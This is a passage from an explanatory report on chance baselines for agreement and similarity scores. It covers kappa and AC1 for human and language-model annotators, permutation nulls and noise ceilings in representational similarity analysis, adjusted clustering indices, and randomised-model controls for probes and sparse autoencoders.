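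Defenders can point to the last column. When only 1% of images contain the concept, a rater who is wrong about 5% of the rest is mistaken in 84% of their "present" answers. Such a rater adds very little information about where the concept is, and κ reflects this while S and AC1 do not. Artstein and Poesio call the low κ values justified because, they argue, reliability means being able to distinguish between categories, and when one category is very common the test is whether raters agree on the rare one.

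When a concept is rare and two raters mark it equally often, κ is close to the proportion of items marked as present by one rater that the other also marks. For the candelabra images that proportion is 2/6, or 0.33, and κ is 0.29. In Gwet's example, seven people received the rare answer from one rater, and none received it from both. The raters agree about almost everyone but have not shown that they can agree on any exception. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, a 2025 paper that compares three language models as annotators, interprets its low values in the same way. In one category the models labelled nearly every answer "False" but did not agree on the exceptions.

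κ describes how well two raters agree on a particular collection of images, but it doesn't measure skill in a way that carries over to collections where the concept is more or less common. To compare how well a model recognizes two concepts, a researcher needs either collections in which both are equally common or separate hit and false-alarm rates.

A low κ can also result from too little evidence. The candelabra table has only two images that both sides mark as present. A standard large-sample formula for the variance of κ, included in Gwet's paper, gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.65, so the table is compatible with anything from no real correspondence to quite a good one.

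In the extreme case, raters give every item the same score. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored a sample of 20 models on a list of attributes. For two of the attributes, the agreement figures cover 14 of these models. The raters agreed on 13 of them for the first attribute and all 14 for the second, and the paper reports κ = 0.00 for both. Complete agreement gives a κ of 1 unless every score is the same, in which case chance agreement is also 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. The zero for the second attribute therefore stands for an undefined value. The paper prefers AC1 here because it "correctly reflects the high agreement". It does, but fourteen identical scores provide no evidence of whether the raters would have noticed a model that deserved a different one.

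Gwet's case for AC1 rests partly on a simulation. When 95% of people had the trait and raters guessed 5% of the time, κ came out 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 less than 1% below it. The simulated raters guess by tossing a coin and are otherwise always right, as in the derivation of AC1, so the result is weak evidence about a model that answers "absent" whenever it is unsure. The dispute is still open. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), some simulations favour AC1 because it varies less from sample to sample, while Vach and Gerke objected in 2023 that replacing κ with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated and does not correct the estimate.

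### Comparing model labels with human labels

Researchers now use language models for much of the labelling they used to pay people to do, and they check the models against human raters with these same coefficients. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a language model judged whether written responses were "crystallized", a category in which it put only 10.3% of all responses. On 100 randomly chosen responses, raw agreement between raters was between 93% and 96%. But κ was only 0.71 between the model and one human rater and 0.66 between the model and the other, compared with 0.80 between the two people. Although the raw figures suggest that the model can replace a human rater, the κ values leave that uncertain, especially as the interval for the 0.66 runs from 0.39 to 0.86.

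The researchers had expected this problem and added responses that were more likely to be in the rare category. On all 200 responses, κ rose to 0.91 and 0.80 for the model and to 0.83 for the two people. Enriching the sample narrows the intervals and gives the raters more rare cases to agree on. It also changes the mix of responses, so the higher values do not measure agreement in the full data.

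The κ between two people is the chance-corrected human ceiling, and it can be low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) collected human labels of political texts for a range of earlier studies. In four of these studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the annotators agreed more than 85% of the time but had an α below 0.45. A model with a κ of 0.4 against one of these annotators might agree with them as well as another person would.

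Raw agreement above the human level is weaker evidence than it seems. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found 95.7% agreement between a language-model pipeline and human annotators, and 92.6% among the annotators, and took this as a sign that the pipeline performs within the range of expert judgment. But most of the labels were "correct". If the labels for the 100 candelabra images had come from two people, they would have agreed on 92% of the images, and a model that always answered "absent" would have agreed with each of them on 94%. The pipeline may well be good, but these percentages don't show that it is.

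A raw score and a corrected score can differ for reasons other than chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen the better of two answers or called a tie, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an agreement rate of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance correction. But correction alone would produce this gap only if the chance level were 0.69, and the paper describes the three verdicts as balanced, which implies a chance level near 0.33. A likely explanation is that the agreement rate leaves out the comparisons that the experts called a tie, while κ includes them. On RewardBench, which has no ties and places the better answer first or second at random, the same model had an agreement rate of 0.956 and a κ of 0.898. A chance level of 0.5 would give a κ of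 0.91, so here the correction explains most of the gap.

### What counts as a good score

Many papers describe κ in words using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, on which values from about 0.6 to 0.8 are "substantial". Other fields use different cut-offs. Content analysts have treated 0.8 as good and 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, and Krippendorff later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". The 0.66 from *The As-If Machine* is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but just below the content analysts' minimum for tentative conclusions.

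Verbal ratings such as "substantial" also don't show which chance level a researcher used. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) reports 86% agreement on its image labels and a "Cohen's κ" of 0.72, which it calls "substantial". It sets the chance level at 0.50, on the grounds that each image involves a choice between two stages of a process, so the coefficient is S rather than κ. If both annotators had given one of the two labels to 80% of the images, the chance level would have been 0.68 and κ would have been 0.56, which is only "moderate".

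Even with the right formula, the same label, such as "moderate", can describe raters of very different skill, because κ depends on the number of categories as well as on accuracy. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, the categories are equally common, and errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. Their κ is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. The label changes from "moderate" to "substantial" although the raters are equally accurate in both cases, because chance agreement is less likely with ten categories.

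## The view that shuffled pairs define zero

Cohen's kappa needs countable answers, which a comparison between a network's activations and people's similarity ratings doesn't provide. Researchers can still get a chance level for this comparison by shuffling which item goes with which. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the permutation null, the distribution of scores to expect if the pairing of items carried no information.

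The idea is simplest to apply to pairs that ought to match. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to caption photographs and another to generate new pictures from the captions. They then measured the cosine similarity between a vision network's activations for each new picture and for its original. For a baseline, they also compared each new picture with 100 randomly chosen photographs. The matched pairs were much more similar.

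### How representational similarity analysis works

RSA does not need activations that match in this way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed it for comparing models with brains, because neuroscientists don't know which unit of a model corresponds to which measurement in a brain. The method has three steps:

1. For each system, calculate how dissimilar every two items are, and put the results in a table with one row and one column per item.
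2. Take the entries above the table's diagonal. The diagonal compares each item with itself, and the entries below it repeat those above.
3. Correlate the two lists of entries.

The toy network from the start of the report represents a cat as (2, 1, 0), a dog as (1, 2, 0) and a candelabra as (0, 1, 2). Suppose it also represents a wolf as (1, 3, 0). The table below lists the six possible pairs, with the network's dissimilarity for each (1 minus the cosine) and a made-up human rating from 0 (identical) to 10 (completely different).

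| Pair | Network | Rank | People | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cat and dog | 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cat and wolf | 0.29 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Wolf and candelabra | 0.58 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Dog and candelabra | 0.60 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Cat and candelabra | 0.80 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The two scales have different units, and nobody has reason to expect a straight-line relationship between them. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, therefore recommend comparing only the order of the entries. One way to do this is Spearman's rank correlation,

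ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / [N(N² − 1)]

where N is the number of pairs. The network and the people disagree only about whether the cat or the wolf is closer to the dog, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

### Why whole items must be shuffled

Four items can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. To get the permutation null, the researcher relabels the items in the human table in each of these orders and recalculates ρ. For example, if "cat" and "candelabra" swap places, every human rating that involved the cat now belongs to the candelabra, and vice versa.

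Over the 24 orders, ρ ranges from −0.71 to 0.94 and averages exactly 0. Only the original order reaches 0.94. The p-value is the share of orders that score at least as high as the original, which is 1/24, or 0.042. No result with four items can have a smaller p-value, even if the two tables match perfectly.

Shuffling the six ratings individually gives a p-value that is too small. The ratings have 720 possible orders, of which six give a ρ of 0.94 or more, so the p-value would be 6/720 = 0.008, a fifth of the correct value. It is too small because the six entries are not independent. Each item appears in three of them, so if the network had represented the candelabra differently, all three of its dissimilarities would have changed together. The entries also constrain one another, since two items that lie very close together, like the dog and the wolf, must lie at similar distances from the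 cat. Shuffling single entries breaks these links and produces tables that no set of four items could have.

Luke Chang warns in a course notebook on the method that shuffling entries may give overly optimistic p-values. The Mantel test shuffles whole rows and columns instead, but Chang finds it too conservative for small samples. He regards the best way to draw inferences from such data as an open question.

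The number of entries grows much faster than the number of items. A study by Kriegeskorte and others used 92 images, which requires 4,186 dissimilarities for a single table (Ritchie, 2022). These dissimilarities are not independent, because they all come from the same 92 images. If they were, a correlation of just 0.03 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Nili and colleagues say that the shuffling test needs at least seven items, because six allow only 720 orders, and their software requires 20. With 20 items there are more than two quintillion orders, so researchers draw a random sample of them and calculate

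p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The 1s count the original order as one of the possibilities.

Because shuffled correlations average 0, subtracting the chance level from an RSA correlation leaves it unchanged. The spread of the shuffled correlations still matters, because it determines how high a correlation must be to be unlikely by chance. Other ways of comparing the same tables have a different chance level. The cosine similarity between the network's six dissimilarities and the six human ratings is 0.98, but its average over the 24 orders is 0.75, since all the entries are positive. Such measures need the null calibration of Gröger and colleagues, or some other correction, before anyone can interpret their size.

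### The noise ceiling

The maximum RSA score is below 1 because people's tables differ from one another. Nili and colleagues estimate lower and upper bounds for this maximum and expect a perfect model's score to fall between them.

The upper estimate is the mean correlation between each person's table and the average of all the people's tables. No other table can have a higher mean correlation with the same data. This estimate is slightly too high because the average includes each person's own noise. The lower estimate instead correlates each person's table with the average of everyone else's. It is slightly too low because the average of the remaining people's tables is a noisy version of the true table.

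If the tables of every two people correlate at r and there are N people, the two numbers are

upper = √[(1 + (N − 1)r) / N]

lower = r√(N − 1) / √[1 + (N − 2)r]

With r = 0.3, the ceiling lies between 0.41 and 0.69 for four people and between 0.52 and 0.58 for twenty. Both bounds approach √0.3, or about 0.55, as more people take part. With four people, a model that correlates at 0.40 could be almost at the ceiling or little more than halfway to it, while with twenty it reaches between 69% and 77% of the ceiling.

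If the best model falls short of the ceiling, Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, they advise improving the experiment, because the data are too noisy to reveal what the model still gets wrong.

### Conclusions about new people and new items

A shuffling test supports a conclusion only about the people and items in the experiment, but researchers usually want to generalize to other people and items. If at least 12 people took part, the software by Nili and colleagues by default calculates a correlation for each person and tests whether these correlations tend to be above zero. This extends the conclusion to new people but not to new items.

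Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that ignoring the choice of items can produce many false positives. They simulated two models that predicted human data equally well over 1,000 items, then simulated experiments on smaller random samples of those items. One model is bound to do slightly better than the other on any such sample. Tests that allowed only for differences between people often gave false positives as a result, and did so more often when there were more people. With 40 people, the false positive rate reached 60%, although the tests should have kept it at 5%. Adding people makes the measurement more precise for the chosen items, so a difference that is due only to the choice of items is more likely to appear significant.

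Their remedy is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment with new items. It draws as many items as the original had, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, then rebuilds the tables and recalculates the score. Entries that compare an item with its own copy must be left out, because every model gets those right. The spread of the scores over many draws shows how much the result depends on the choice of items. The bootstrap can resample people in the same way.

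Resampling people and items together introduces a further complication, because it counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by combining three variances:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from items) − variance from both together

Suppose differences between people contribute a variance of 1, differences between items 4, and noise 2, so the correct total is 7. Resampling people alone gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling items alone gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both gives 1 + 4 + 3 × 2 = 11. The corrected value is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In the simulations, the method was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 items.

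Researchers can also use the bootstrap to compare two models, which shuffling does not allow. Shuffling the items simulates the case where neither model is related to the human data, but to test whether one model is better than the other, researchers need to know what happens when both are related to the data equally well.

### Correcting the comparison of groupings

People often sort items into categories instead of rating how similar they are. Researchers can group a model's representations too, using an algorithm that clusters nearby items, and then measure how well the two groupings match. They cannot apply kappa directly, because the model's clusters have no names and nobody knows in advance which one corresponds to "birds".

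The Rand index avoids this by using pairs of items. It is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Suppose people sort six items into ABC and DEF, and a model sorts them into ABD and CEF. Of the 15 pairs, two (AB and EF) are together in both groupings and five (AE, AF, BE, BF and CD) are apart in both, so the Rand index is 7/15, or about 0.47.

To find the chance level, keep the model's group sizes and shuffle the items. Six items can form two groups of three in ten ways. One is identical to the human grouping and has a Rand index of 1. Each of the other nine has one item from each human group in the wrong place and scores 7/15. The average is (1 + 9 × 7/15) / 10 = 0.52, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is

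ARI = (Rand index − average over shuffles) / (1 − average over shuffles) = (0.47 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = −0.11

Nearly half the pairs match, yet the model does slightly worse than random groupings do on average. With two groups of three, every grouping that differs from the human one scores −0.11, so the negative value does not mean that the model has reversed the human categories. A perfect match would score 1, but one shuffle in ten would also produce it, so six items are too few to establish that agreement isn't due to chance.

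The ARI is Cohen's kappa with each pair treated as an item and "together" and "apart" as the two possible answers. In both the human and model groupings, 6 of the 15 pairs are "together", so the chance level is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, the same as the average over shuffles.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same correction to a different measure. Mutual information (MI) is the amount, in bits, that an item's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. If nᵢⱼ of the n items are in human group i and model group j, and these groups have aᵢ and bⱼ items in total, then

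MI = sum over all i and j of (nᵢⱼ / n) × log₂[n × nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ × bⱼ)]

AMI = (MI − average MI over shuffles) / (maximum MI − average MI over shuffles)

The maximum is usually the average of the two groupings' entropies, where a grouping's entropy is its mutual information with itself. For the six items, each grouping's entropy is 1 bit, MI is 0.08 and the average MI over shuffles is 0.17. AMI is therefore (0.08 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = −0.11. This equals the ARI only because the example has two possible outcomes, and in larger examples AMI and ARI usually differ.

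Without the correction, a model can raise its mutual information (MI) by making many small groups. Dividing MI by the maximum gives normalised mutual information (NMI), which many studies report. A model that puts each of the six items in its own group, the counterpart of the model that always answers "absent", has not found any categories. But its NMI is 0.56 and its Rand index is 0.60, compared with 0.08 and 0.47 for the model that gets four of the six items right. The model with six groups has an ARI and AMI of 0, because shuffling groups of one item changes nothing.

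### Language-model clusters and human categories

Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used these indices to compare more than 40 models with human categories. Their human data come from three classic psychology experiments, published between 1973 and 1978, in which people judged whether and how well items belonged to categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

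The researchers clustered each model's embeddings of the items with k-means, which looks for a given number of centres and assigns each item to the nearest one. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories and averaged the results over 100 random starting points. They calculated AMI, NMI and ARI, and compared the scores with those of a random clustering.

The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings, which a model assigns to words before processing any context, and about 0.55 for the best layer of each model. All the models did better than random clustering. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, and in English a model's size had no systematic relationship to its score. OLMo-7B, whose developers released versions from different points in training, had an AMI near zero after 1,000 training steps and about 0.45 after 100,000.

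An AMI of 0.55 means the clusters are a little more than halfway from a random grouping to a perfect match. Choosing the best layer raises the score somewhat, because the highest of several chance results tends to be above zero. A researcher can correct for this by choosing the best layer again in every shuffle. With hundreds of items, the increase is probably small compared with 0.55.

A more serious problem is that the paper's detailed results for static embeddings are much too low to fit its average of 0.45. BERT-large has an AMI of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three datasets, and Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, has less than 0.04 on each. The same table also contains negative NMI values, which are impossible, so either the researchers subtracted a random baseline or the column is mislabeled. The conclusion that most models group words better than chance still holds, but the size of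 the effect for static embeddings is uncertain.

### What a shuffled null rules out

Shuffling tests the hypothesis that two systems are unrelated, which specialists in RSA consider easy to reject. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in a brain region "a very low bar" for a model. In their simulated data, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the reference table, although several of the correlations were very small. Schütt and colleagues likewise expect most models to pass a test against chance. Almost any system that processes images will place two nearly identical photographs close together, so correlations between tables tend to be positive even for very different representations.

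A model can easily beat shuffled pairs even if it only separates living from non-living things. Such a model treats all living things as the same, so it cannot tell a dog from a goldfish. It also treats all non-living things as the same, and every living thing as different from every non-living one. Suppose people rate every pair of one living and one non-living item as more dissimilar than any pair of the same kind. The model's correlation with their ratings is then highest when its two groups match theirs. Eight items, four of each kind, can form two groups of four in 35 ways, so the model gets a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. With ten items of each kind there are 92,378 ways, and p is about 0.00001.

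With 20 items, its Spearman correlation with the human table would also be high, at 0.86, so a reader who saw only this figure and the p-value would think the model organises objects much as people do.

Part of the problem is the coefficient. Because the model assigns the same dissimilarity to many pairs, its table is full of ties, and Spearman's formula for tied ranks is generous to it. Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ_A for such cases. It takes every two entries in the table and checks whether both systems put them in the same order:

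τ_A = (number in the same order − number in the opposite order) / total number

In τ_A, ties add nothing to the numerator but still count in the total, so the living/non-living model's score falls from 0.86 to 0.50. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, two models that contained only categories scored significantly higher than the true model on Spearman's correlation, while the true model scored highest on τ_A. But τ_A changes only the size of the score, and the living/non-living model still passes the shuffling test with the same tiny p-value.

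Groupings have the same weakness. A model can get an AMI well above zero by recognizing the broad kinds of things in a list. Even a perfect AMI doesn't measure how the members of a category relate to one another, because the index treats them as interchangeable.

Shani and colleagues tested that internal structure separately. They measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. BERT-large's static embeddings reached a correlation of 0.38 on one dataset, but those of most models that generate text stayed below 0.15. The layers that best separated the categories generally did even worse. On the same dataset, BERT-large's best layer for categories scored −0.12. The models therefore did better than random grouping, but their embeddings captured little of which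 items people consider typical.

### Shuffling within categories

A researcher can make the null stricter by restricting which items can be swapped. If living things are swapped only with other living things, and non-living things only with other non-living things, every shuffle preserves the division between the two groups. Any agreement that comes from this division is then part of the chance level, and a model must match human concepts beyond it to score above chance.

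In the four-item example, keeping the candelabra in place and shuffling only the three animals leaves six orders. The correlation is 0.94 for the original order, 0.77 for four others and 0.60 for the last, with an average of 0.77. Most of the original correlation therefore comes from the difference between the candelabra and the animals. With 0.77 as the chance level, the corrected score is (0.94 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), which is 0.75 when calculated from unrounded values. The p-value rises from 1/24 to 1/6, so three animals are too few to show that the network and the people agree about animals.

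The model that distinguishes only living from non-living things fails this test no matter how many items there are. Swapping two living things leaves its table unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same correlation as the original. Its corrected score is therefore 0 and its p-value is 1.

The same restriction would make the test by Lad and colleagues stricter. One of their redrawn pictures shows a German shepherd. Few randomly chosen photographs are likely to show a dog, so the picture can beat them just by looking like a dog. If the comparison photographs all showed German shepherds, the picture would have to preserve something about that particular animal or scene.

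A restricted null counts a model's ability to distinguish living from non-living things as chance, even though this distinction is one of the most important that people make and a model that has learned it does share something with them. The right null therefore depends on the claim. An unrestricted shuffle is adequate for the claim that a model distinguishes living from non-living things, but the claim that it relates animals to one another as people do needs a shuffle within the animals. Reporting both results shows how much of the agreement comes from the broad division.

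The categories can also be too fine. If 20 items form ten pairs of close relatives, such as dog and wolf, and items can be swapped only within their pair, there are 1,024 possible orders and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. If every item is in its own category, the only possible order is the original, so there are no shuffled orders to compare it with. A stricter null therefore requires more items in each category.

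Restricted shuffling controls only for alternative explanations that sort items into groups, not for properties that vary by degrees, such as size and brightness. A model that arranged animals by image size could still pass a test that shuffles only among animals if people's ratings also happened to follow size.

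## The view that a trained model must beat a random one

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it can still pass a shuffling test, because similar pictures give it similar activations. Suppose the pixel values of three photographs have the same cosine similarities as the toy representations from the start of the report: 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.4 for dog and candelabra, and 0.2 for cat and candelabra. The first layer of a random network multiplies the pixels by random weights, adds up the results in each unit and replaces negative sums with zero. If the layer has many units and its weights follow a bell curve around zero, two pictures whose vectors meet at an angle θ leave it with a cosine similarity of about

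[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

The three similarities become 0.83, 0.54 and 0.42. Their order stays the same, so the candelabra is still the odd one out and the random network agrees with people.

Researchers who use a randomised model as the baseline argue that a score is evidence about what a model learned only if a model that learned nothing scores lower. This view matters most in interpretability, where researchers have often treated high scores as evidence that a method has found the concepts a model uses.

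### Earlier controls with random labels and random concepts

The idea is older than the current methods. In the 2010s, researchers often studied language models with probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's activations to predict a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun. A probe is itself trained and may memorise which words are nouns, so high accuracy is weaker evidence that the model represents the property than it first seemed.

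Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, measured this with control tasks. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps it the same throughout, so that "cat" might always belong to category 7. Since nothing about the language determines these labels, the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

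If two probes both get 97% on the real task, but the first gets 95% on the control task and the second gets 70%, their selectivities are 2 and 27 points, and only the second probe's result gives much reason to credit the model.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but those on the second were much more selective. Probes on the second layer were also about as accurate as probes on a random representation, and differed from them only in selectivity.

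Later work questioned whether control tasks isolate the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve them by returning the label each word had in training, and the most common label for new words. If 5% of the test words are new and 90% of the labels differ from the most common one, the table is wrong only 4.5% of the time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model was random. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so making words easy to tell apart can lower a model's selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property.

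Been Kim and colleagues introduced a related control in 2018 with TCAV, a method for testing whether a concept such as "striped" influences a network's answers. TCAV finds the direction that separates the activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures. Its score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction makes the answer "zebra" more likely. A direction fitted to two sets of random pictures can also score high by chance, so the researchers repeat the procedure with many random sets and check whether "striped" scores differently.

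Both controls use the trained network and randomise the labels or the examples. A different test randomises the network itself. Adebayo and colleagues applied it in 2018 to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its first part, the encoder, turns the activations x into a long list of numbers z₁ to zₘ, nearly all of them zero. Its second part, the decoder, has a direction d for each number and uses them to rebuild the activations:

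x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each entry in the list is a feature, which is active when its number is above zero. In the original design, training minimises

(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead.

An SAE for the three-unit toy network might have four features, with the directions (1, 1, 0) for animals, (1, 0, 0) for cats, (0, 1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 2) for candelabras. The cat (2, 1, 0) is then one part animal and one part cat, and the wolf (1, 3, 0) is one part animal and two parts dog. Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2,304 activations as 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparison.

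### Auto-interpretability scores

Nobody can inspect 73,728 features by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. One model reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description. A judge, usually another call to a language model, then uses only the description to predict where the feature is active in new texts. The auto-interpretability score measures how often these predictions are right.

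The test has two common versions. In detection, the judge decides whether a whole text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the text's tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model processes) are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a feature for American football positions, especially the tight end. Marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches are wrong. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes fuzzing as stricter because it focuses on the tokens where the feature is active.

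The score from guessing depends on the mix of texts. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that do not, so flipping a coin and always answering "no" both score 0.5. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, used 4 activating texts and 10 random ones. Flipping a coin still scores 0.5, but always answering "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71.

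The choice of baseline affects how good a typical result looks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the SAEBench test on a widely used SAE and got an average of 0.839. That is 68% of the way from a coin flip's score to a perfect score, but only 44% of the way from the score of a judge that always answers "no".

Some studies avoid the problem by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the judge rates a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the proportion of activating examples. Other choices also matter, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in auto-interpretability scores to how researchers set up the procedure.

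Units from a trained model do not always score well above 0.5 on a balanced detection test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports scores of 0.565 for units from a small conventional network, and 0.605 and 0.667 for units from two larger ones. All three networks were trained, so comparing a sparse model with them can show the benefit of the sparse design but not the benefit of training.

### Trained and randomised language models

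Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions and a noise control. The versions differ in what they do to the weights and to the embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input:

| Version | What is random | What remains of the trained model |
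|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights | The mean and variance of each table of weights |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | All weights except the embeddings and the matching output weights | The same, plus those token weights |
| Noise control | The embedding of each token, drawn again every time the token occurs | All the weights after the input |

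They drew 100 features from each SAE and used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write and judge the descriptions. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control's scores stayed near 0.5. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest model. Results were similar with detection scoring and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

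The noise control rules out the simplest explanation for the high scores, that the judge gives them to any description. A model with trained weights but inconsistent token vectors scores near chance, while one with random weights and consistent token vectors scores almost as well as the trained model. Most of the trained model's score therefore seems achievable without training, as long as each token has the same vector whenever it occurs.

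Individual features support this. One feature in layer 20 of a fully randomised model was most active on the token "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described its tokens as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature, from a random model with trained embeddings, was active on "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. A judge given that description will recognise most of the marked tokens, even though the feature may be inactive on "tiny" and "huge". By contrast, a feature in layer 8 of the trained model was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

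### A measure that separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its most activating texts, its token entropy is

H = −(sum over all tokens t of pₜ × log₂ pₜ)

A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one equally active on "small", "tiny", "large" and "huge" has an entropy of 2 bits.

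In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later layers combine tokens into more general concepts. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. But the noise control had high entropy at every layer because its features were active on a wide variety of tokens with no describable pattern, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept.

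Entropy is more informative when considered together with the auto-interpretability score. In the randomised versions of the largest model, features that were active on more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and a high score. These features responded to many different tokens, but a short description still predicted where they would activate. An average over 100 features does not show this difference. Heap and colleagues call the entropy analysis preliminary, and it covers one family of models.

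The paper's emphasis has changed along with the evidence. The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In the version they presented at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues fault the metrics and do not argue that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

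- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each feature responds to. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

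They ran two tests besides auto-interpretability. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best predicts a known label, such as the profession in a biography, and measures its accuracy. Causal editing changes features to alter one fact in the model, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same. In the headline results, the baselines scored 0.87 and ordinary SAEs 0.90 on interpretability, with 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

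These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline matches the ordinary SAE on all of them:

| | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | not listed here | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | about 30% of features above 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers repeated the probing and editing tests with three random seeds, two SAE designs and three combinations of model and layer. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Match" therefore fairly describes the best baselines but not random baselines in general.

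The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but a learned direction could still point a good part of the way towards a real concept. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the baseline's performance therefore does not depend on the extra freedom.

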